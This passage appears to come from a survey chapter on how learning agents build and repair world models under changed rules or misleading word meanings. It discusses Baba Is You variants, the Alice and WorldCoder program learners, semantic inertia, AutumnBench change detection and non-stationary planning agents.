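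*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could plan without knowing which shift has occurred. The agent assigns probabilities to possible versions of the environment and to possible states, and uses both to choose actions. In the cave, an agent that considered the hot rule and the red rule equally likely would expect to lose 5 health on average by stepping onto the blue flame. It would go around the flame if it expected to lose less health that way.

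## Failures when names mislead or the rules change

A language model's prior knowledge can mislead it in a world that uses familiar words differently. A correct rule can also fail if the world changes after the agent learns it.

### The same puzzle with unrelated words

Baba Is You is a puzzle game whose rules are sentences on the board. Walls block movement while the blocks WALL, IS and STOP stand in a row, but not once the player pushes one of the blocks out of line. *Baba in Wonderland* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces the words for properties with unrelated ones. STOP becomes EAT, PUSH becomes GROW, and YOU, which puts an object under the player's control, becomes STRANGE. The rest of the game is unchanged. The learner isn't told what the new words mean, so it has to discover from its own moves that "WALL IS EAT" makes walls block movement.

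The learners explored 32 levels and wrote their programs with GPT-5.4. The test used transitions from people's solutions to the same levels. Most of these are ordinary steps, so a second score counts each type of transition equally. Two transitions are of the same type if they have the same action and the same resulting changes to objects. The 2,476 transitions fall into 595 types.

| Learner | Words | All transitions | Types counted equally | Language-model calls |
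|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | Original | 0.920 | 0.862 | 97 |
| WorldCoder | Unrelated | 0.568 | 0.198 | 57 |
| WorldCoder, allowed to continue | Unrelated | 0.869 | 0.755 | 100 |
| Alice | Original | 0.993 | 0.992 | 26 |
| Alice | Unrelated | 0.982 | 0.973 | 100 |

The fall from 0.862 to 0.198 overstates the effect of the words, because the test stopped WorldCoder after 15 failed attempts to repair one error. When Seo and colleagues let it continue to 100 calls, it reached 0.755. Their own system, Alice, lost little accuracy but needed almost four times as many calls, so the familiar words had evidently greatly reduced the work it had to do.

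Most of these figures come from single runs. But two other methods also did worse with unrelated words when they learned from a fixed log and predicted transitions on eight unseen levels. With types counted equally, GIF-MCTS fell from 0.799 to 0.628, Lehrach and colleagues' method from 0.928 to 0.734, and Alice from 1.000 to 0.932.

Unrelated words might hurt because they give no useful hint or a wrong one. GROW, for example, might lead a language model to expect an object to get bigger. A version with meaningless labels such as P1 and P2 would separate the two effects.

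### How Alice uses rejected revisions

In the six-step log, program C fixed step 5, where a goblin hit the agent, but broke step 6, which the earlier program had predicted correctly. WorldCoder would keep C as a candidate with a certain score. Alice would reject C, but would also use the fact that step 6 was the one that broke. It works as follows:

1. The agent meets a transition that its program predicts wrongly, and a language model proposes a revision.
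2. Ordinary code runs the revision on the whole log. Alice accepts it only if it predicts the new transition and every transition that the old program got right.
3. If the revision fixes the new transition but loses old ones, Alice looks at which ones it lost. Alice keeps its correctly predicted transitions in classes, and splits any class in which the revision lost some transitions and kept others.
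4. Alice picks up to three classes that contain lost transitions, and shows the language model one lost transition from each. The language model then tries again.

If $E(P)$ is the set of transitions that the current program $P$ predicts correctly, and $Q$ is the rejected revision, the lost transitions are

$$E(P) \setminus E(Q)$$

Splitting the class makes sense because the old program treated all its transitions alike, while the revision suggests they follow different rules. In one level, the player's character walked into a row of text blocks and pushed them. The program had no rule for pushing text. The first revision moved the blocks correctly, but in an earlier transition from another level it also moved a tile and a wall that should have stayed put. Alice split the class and showed the language model this earlier transition. The next revision got both cases right.

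A revision can also break old cases because of a coding mistake, and the resulting split is then meaningless. Such splits may partly explain why Alice's classes were less tidy with unrelated words. Most transitions of the same type shared a class in both versions, but the proportion in their type's main class fell from 98% to 79%.

Choosing counterexamples from different classes seems to make them more useful. When Alice gave the language model one lost transition from each of three classes, it scored 0.932 on the unseen levels, with types counted equally. It scored 0.809 when all three came from a single class.

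Alice also uses the classes to decide what to try next. It considers actions not yet tried in states it has already reached, and gives each one the score

$$\text{novelty} + 0.05 \times \text{expected rarity}$$

Novelty is the distance between a case and the most similar recorded ones, in a learned representation that places members of a class close together. The rarity of a class is $-\ln$ of its share of the transitions, so a class with 1% of the transitions has a rarity of 4.6 and one with half has 0.7. The class is unknown until Alice acts, so Alice estimates the probability of each class from the similarity to past cases. Without the rarity term, the agent collected many variants of familiar cases. Breadth-first exploration was the least efficient method.

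Most of the remaining errors involve rare combinations. For example, the sentence ROCK IS ROCK prevents ROCK IS FLAG from turning rocks into flags, but Alice's program still turned them into flags. The log has too few examples of this rule, and better counterexamples can't solve that problem.

The game is deterministic, and Alice depends on that. If goblins sometimes missed, a correct revision could fail to account for an old transition by chance, and Alice would reject the revision.

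### The pull of familiar meanings

A wrong expectation can persist even when the correct rule is stated. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, call this *semantic inertia* and tested it with Baba Is You rules that contradict common sense, such as WALL IS YOU. They scored each model by subtracting the probability it gave the common-sense answer from the probability it gave the answer that follows from the rule. Llama-3-70B scored −0.18 when the rules were in English, worse than its 8-billion-parameter version, and +0.29 when the rules were in code.

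They also had models solve whole levels. The table gives the share solved.

| Method | Rules fit common sense | Rules conflict with it | Rules change during the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves | 58% | 13% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a script to solve the level | 69% | 31% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, writing a script | 62% | 53% | 42% |
| TheoryCoder with GPT-4o | 62% | 53% | 52% |
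| Small model trained on single examples | 89% | 60% | 48% |
| Small model trained on contradictory pairs | 93% | 76% | 62% |
| People | 96% | 82% | 78% |

People also did worse when the rules conflicted with common sense, so those levels may simply be harder. The table shows no sign that larger models have more trouble setting common sense aside. By writing scripts, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 solved only 11% of the conflicting levels, while the 72-billion one solved 53%.

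The last two models in the table, listed just before the human results, are versions of Qwen2.5-7B that Xu and colleagues trained to write a world model for a planner to use. Each contradictory pair in the training data showed the same board twice, once with WALL IS STOP and once with WALL IS PASS, along with the correct program for each. The model could get both right only by reading the rule. This training helped most on the conflicting levels, where it added 16 points.

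Writing code reduces the influence of familiar words but doesn't remove it, since WorldCoder also writes code and still did worse in Baba in Wonderland. The two tests also differ because Xu and colleagues let the model read a rule whose words it understands, while the learner in Baba in Wonderland has to work out what the words mean.

### Has the rule changed, or was it never right?

When a Baba Is You player breaks up the sentence WALL IS STOP, the walls behave differently, but the game still reads sentences the same way. A program that reads the sentences therefore remains correct. In other worlds, the rules change without any visible text stating the new ones.

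Suppose the agent on our grid has stepped onto fire 40 times and lost 10 health each time. At step 500 it has to cross a fire to reach an exit, and it loses no health. At least four explanations are possible, and the agent can tell them apart with further tests.

| Explanation | What further tests would probably show |
|---|---|
| The rule has changed | Fires like the earlier ones are now harmless every time |
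| The rule was never right | Fires like the earlier ones still burn, and this case differs in some way, such as new boots |
| Chance | Repeating the same step sometimes burns the agent and sometimes doesn't |
| Perception error | A second reading shows that the health did fall, or that the cell held no fire |

A single surprise is usually weak evidence of change. Suppose the agent misreads its health 2% of the time, and there is a 0.1% chance that fire has become harmless since the last burn. If the agent steps into fire once and sees no damage, a misreading is 20 times as likely as a change. After two such steps, a change is 2.5 times as likely as two misreadings, and after three, it is 125 times as likely as three misreadings. This assumes that misreadings are independent. A broken health display would be wrong every time, so the agent should also check that the display still responds to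 other kinds of damage.

Telling a changed rule from one that lacked a condition is harder. If an action used to remove 10 health and now removes none in the same recorded state, no deterministic program that reads only the state and action can predict both outcomes. But the recorded state may omit something relevant, such as the position of a lever that the agent pulled at step 480. If the agent can restore an earlier state, it can repeat the run without pulling the lever. If the action then removes 10 health again, the agent has found a missing condition and should add it to the rule.

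### Detecting a change in AutumnBench

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds that includes a change-detection task. The agent first explores a world with no goal or reward, then enters a version in which one rule changes partway through. It has to say at which step the change first showed. Two other tasks ask the agent to fill in hidden cells and to reach a target arrangement.

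The change counts from the first observation that would have been impossible under the old rules. The agent scores 1 for naming that step or the one before, and 0 for anything earlier. If the change came at step $t^*$ and the agent names a later step $t$, its score is

$$\frac{1.377}{1 - x e^{-x}} - 1.178, \qquad x = \frac{t}{t^*}$$

For a change at step 20, naming step 40 scores 0.71, and even a very late answer scores about 0.2.

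| Model | Overall | Change detection | Hidden cells | Reaching a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

People scored 90.2% overall and beat the five models in the original comparison on all three tasks. Warrier and colleagues gave each problem to 20 people and used the 80th-percentile score, to allow for participants who made little effort, so the 90.2% doesn't represent an average person. Each model had one attempt per problem.

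Claude Opus 4.6, added later, did much better than the older models on the other two tasks but not on change detection. Very late answers still earn about 20%, so an average of 20% or less suggests the models often reported a change too early or never found one. All of these models are now well behind the frontier, so current ones may do better.

An agent can't recognise a change if its original model of the world was wrong. In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet concluded that the left key moved a blue cell right and that the other three keys moved it left. It had tried the keys and clicked on cells, but had never waited. In the test phase, the cell moved while nobody pressed anything, so it had probably been moving by itself all along. Each of the five original models spent less than 7% of its varied actions on waiting and resetting combined, while people spent about 25%. People also tended to repeat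 similar actions before and after a reset, which is a good way to isolate the effect of one difference.

An agent can do poorly even with a correct model. Warrier and colleagues also tested an agent that had each world's true program, and it still did worse than people on all three tasks. For change detection, it took random actions in the original and changed worlds and looked for the first difference between them. But random actions may never trigger the change, and in the 17 worlds that involve chance, even two runs of the same world can differ.

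For learned models that predict probabilities, Warrier and colleagues suggest reporting a change when an observation is much more surprising than usual:

$$-\log \hat{p}(x_t) > \kappa\, H$$

Here $\hat{p}(x_t)$ is the probability the model gave to what happened, $H$ is the entropy of its prediction, or its expected surprise, and $\kappa$ is a threshold set on other data. Suppose $\kappa = 2$. If a goblin hits 90% of the time, a miss has a surprise of 3.3 bits and the entropy is 0.47 bits, so every ordinary miss sets off a false alarm. If a goblin hits half the time, a hit and a miss both have a surprise of 1 bit and the entropy is also 1 bit, so the alarm never goes off, even if the goblin stops attacking for good. A learner has to add up evidence over several encounters to notice this change. If the goblin still hit half the time, ten misses in a row would happen in only about one in 1,000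 sequences of ten.

### Exceptions, retractions, dated rules and relearning

Suppose the agent's program contains the rule "hot things hurt", and the agent has confirmed that fire is now harmless but lava still hurts. The table compares four ways to repair the program.

| Repair | Prediction for fire | Prediction for lava | Fits the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exception: "hot things hurt, except fire" | Harmless | Harmful | No |
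| Retract the rule | Harmless | Harmless (wrong) | No |
| Date the change: "from step 500, fire is harmless" | Harmless | Harmful | Yes |
| Discard everything and relearn | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | Not applicable |

Learners that require a program to fit the whole log can't make the first repair, because the exception wrongly predicts the 40 earlier burns. Alice would reject it because it no longer explains transitions that the old program did, and would reject every other correct program that ignores the date. It would then run out of attempts, even though its language model had found the current rule. Pooling old and new results also works poorly, because after 40 burns and three harmless steps, a simple average still gives fire a 93% chance of hurting.

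Deleting a rule makes sense if it was never right, but the metarule learner of Crespo-Fernández and colleagues deletes any rule that makes a false prediction. One harmless fire could therefore stop it from predicting that lava is dangerous.

Dated rules preserve the most information. The history check can compare each transition with the rules in force at the time, and the agent can restore the old rule if fire becomes dangerous again. But a learner can explain away any error by adding a date. For example, the rule "goblins hit until step 5 and stopped at step 6" fits the six-step log perfectly. The learner therefore needs to penalise each date, as it does other complications, and repeat the test before accepting a new date.

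None of the repairs determines how far the change extends. If fire has become harmless, all hot things may have too, and the agent would be safer testing this on a candle than on lava.

### Planning agents that repair their models

*Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that relearns only the doubtful parts of its model. The paper's example is a warehouse robot that has to keep working when a spill blocks a corridor or makes its gripper slippery, without being told that anything has changed.

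The robot's model gives each action preconditions and several possible effects, each with a probability. When a result contradicts the model, the robot marks the parts that may be wrong. For each doubtful predicate, it considers whether an action requires it to be true, requires it to be false or ignores it. It then builds two models that differ only on that point, and a planner looks for a plan for which they predict different results. For example, the robot can test whether putting down a box requires a full hand by trying the action with an empty hand. It carries out the plan, keeps the model that matches the result, and repeats the test to estimate the probabilities.

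This can save a lot of work. With four predicates, an action has $3^4 = 81$ possible sets of preconditions, but only three if just one predicate is in doubt. Karia and colleagues report that their agent needed much less experience than the planning and reinforcement-learning methods they compared it with, and performed almost as well as an agent that knew about every change in advance.

A contradiction here means a result that the model gives zero probability. If the gripper used to drop boxes 10% of the time and now drops them 60% of the time, no single result contradicts the model. The agent would have to compare frequencies to notice the change, as with the goblin that stopped attacking.

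Other agents look for a way around the problem instead of a better rule. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) combines a symbolic planner with reinforcement learning in a grid world inspired by Minecraft. When a change blocks a plan, the agent learns by trial and error how to get past the obstacle, then resumes the plan. It needed less experience than methods that retrain an existing policy. The agent in *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) also learns to get past a failure, but then makes a new plan from wherever it ends up, so it doesn't have to return to the old one. Both approaches can get an agent moving again quickly, but unless it also corrects the rule that failed, its planner may make the same mistake elsewhere.

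All these agents start repairs when a plan fails, so they can miss changes that would help them. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) describes this problem in agents that learn their behaviour inside a world model. Because the model doesn't include the change, the learned behaviour may never lead the agent to encounter it, and the model stays out of date. To discover that fire has become harmless, an agent would have to retest its old rules from time to time, even those that have never failed, and would sometimes be burned as a result.
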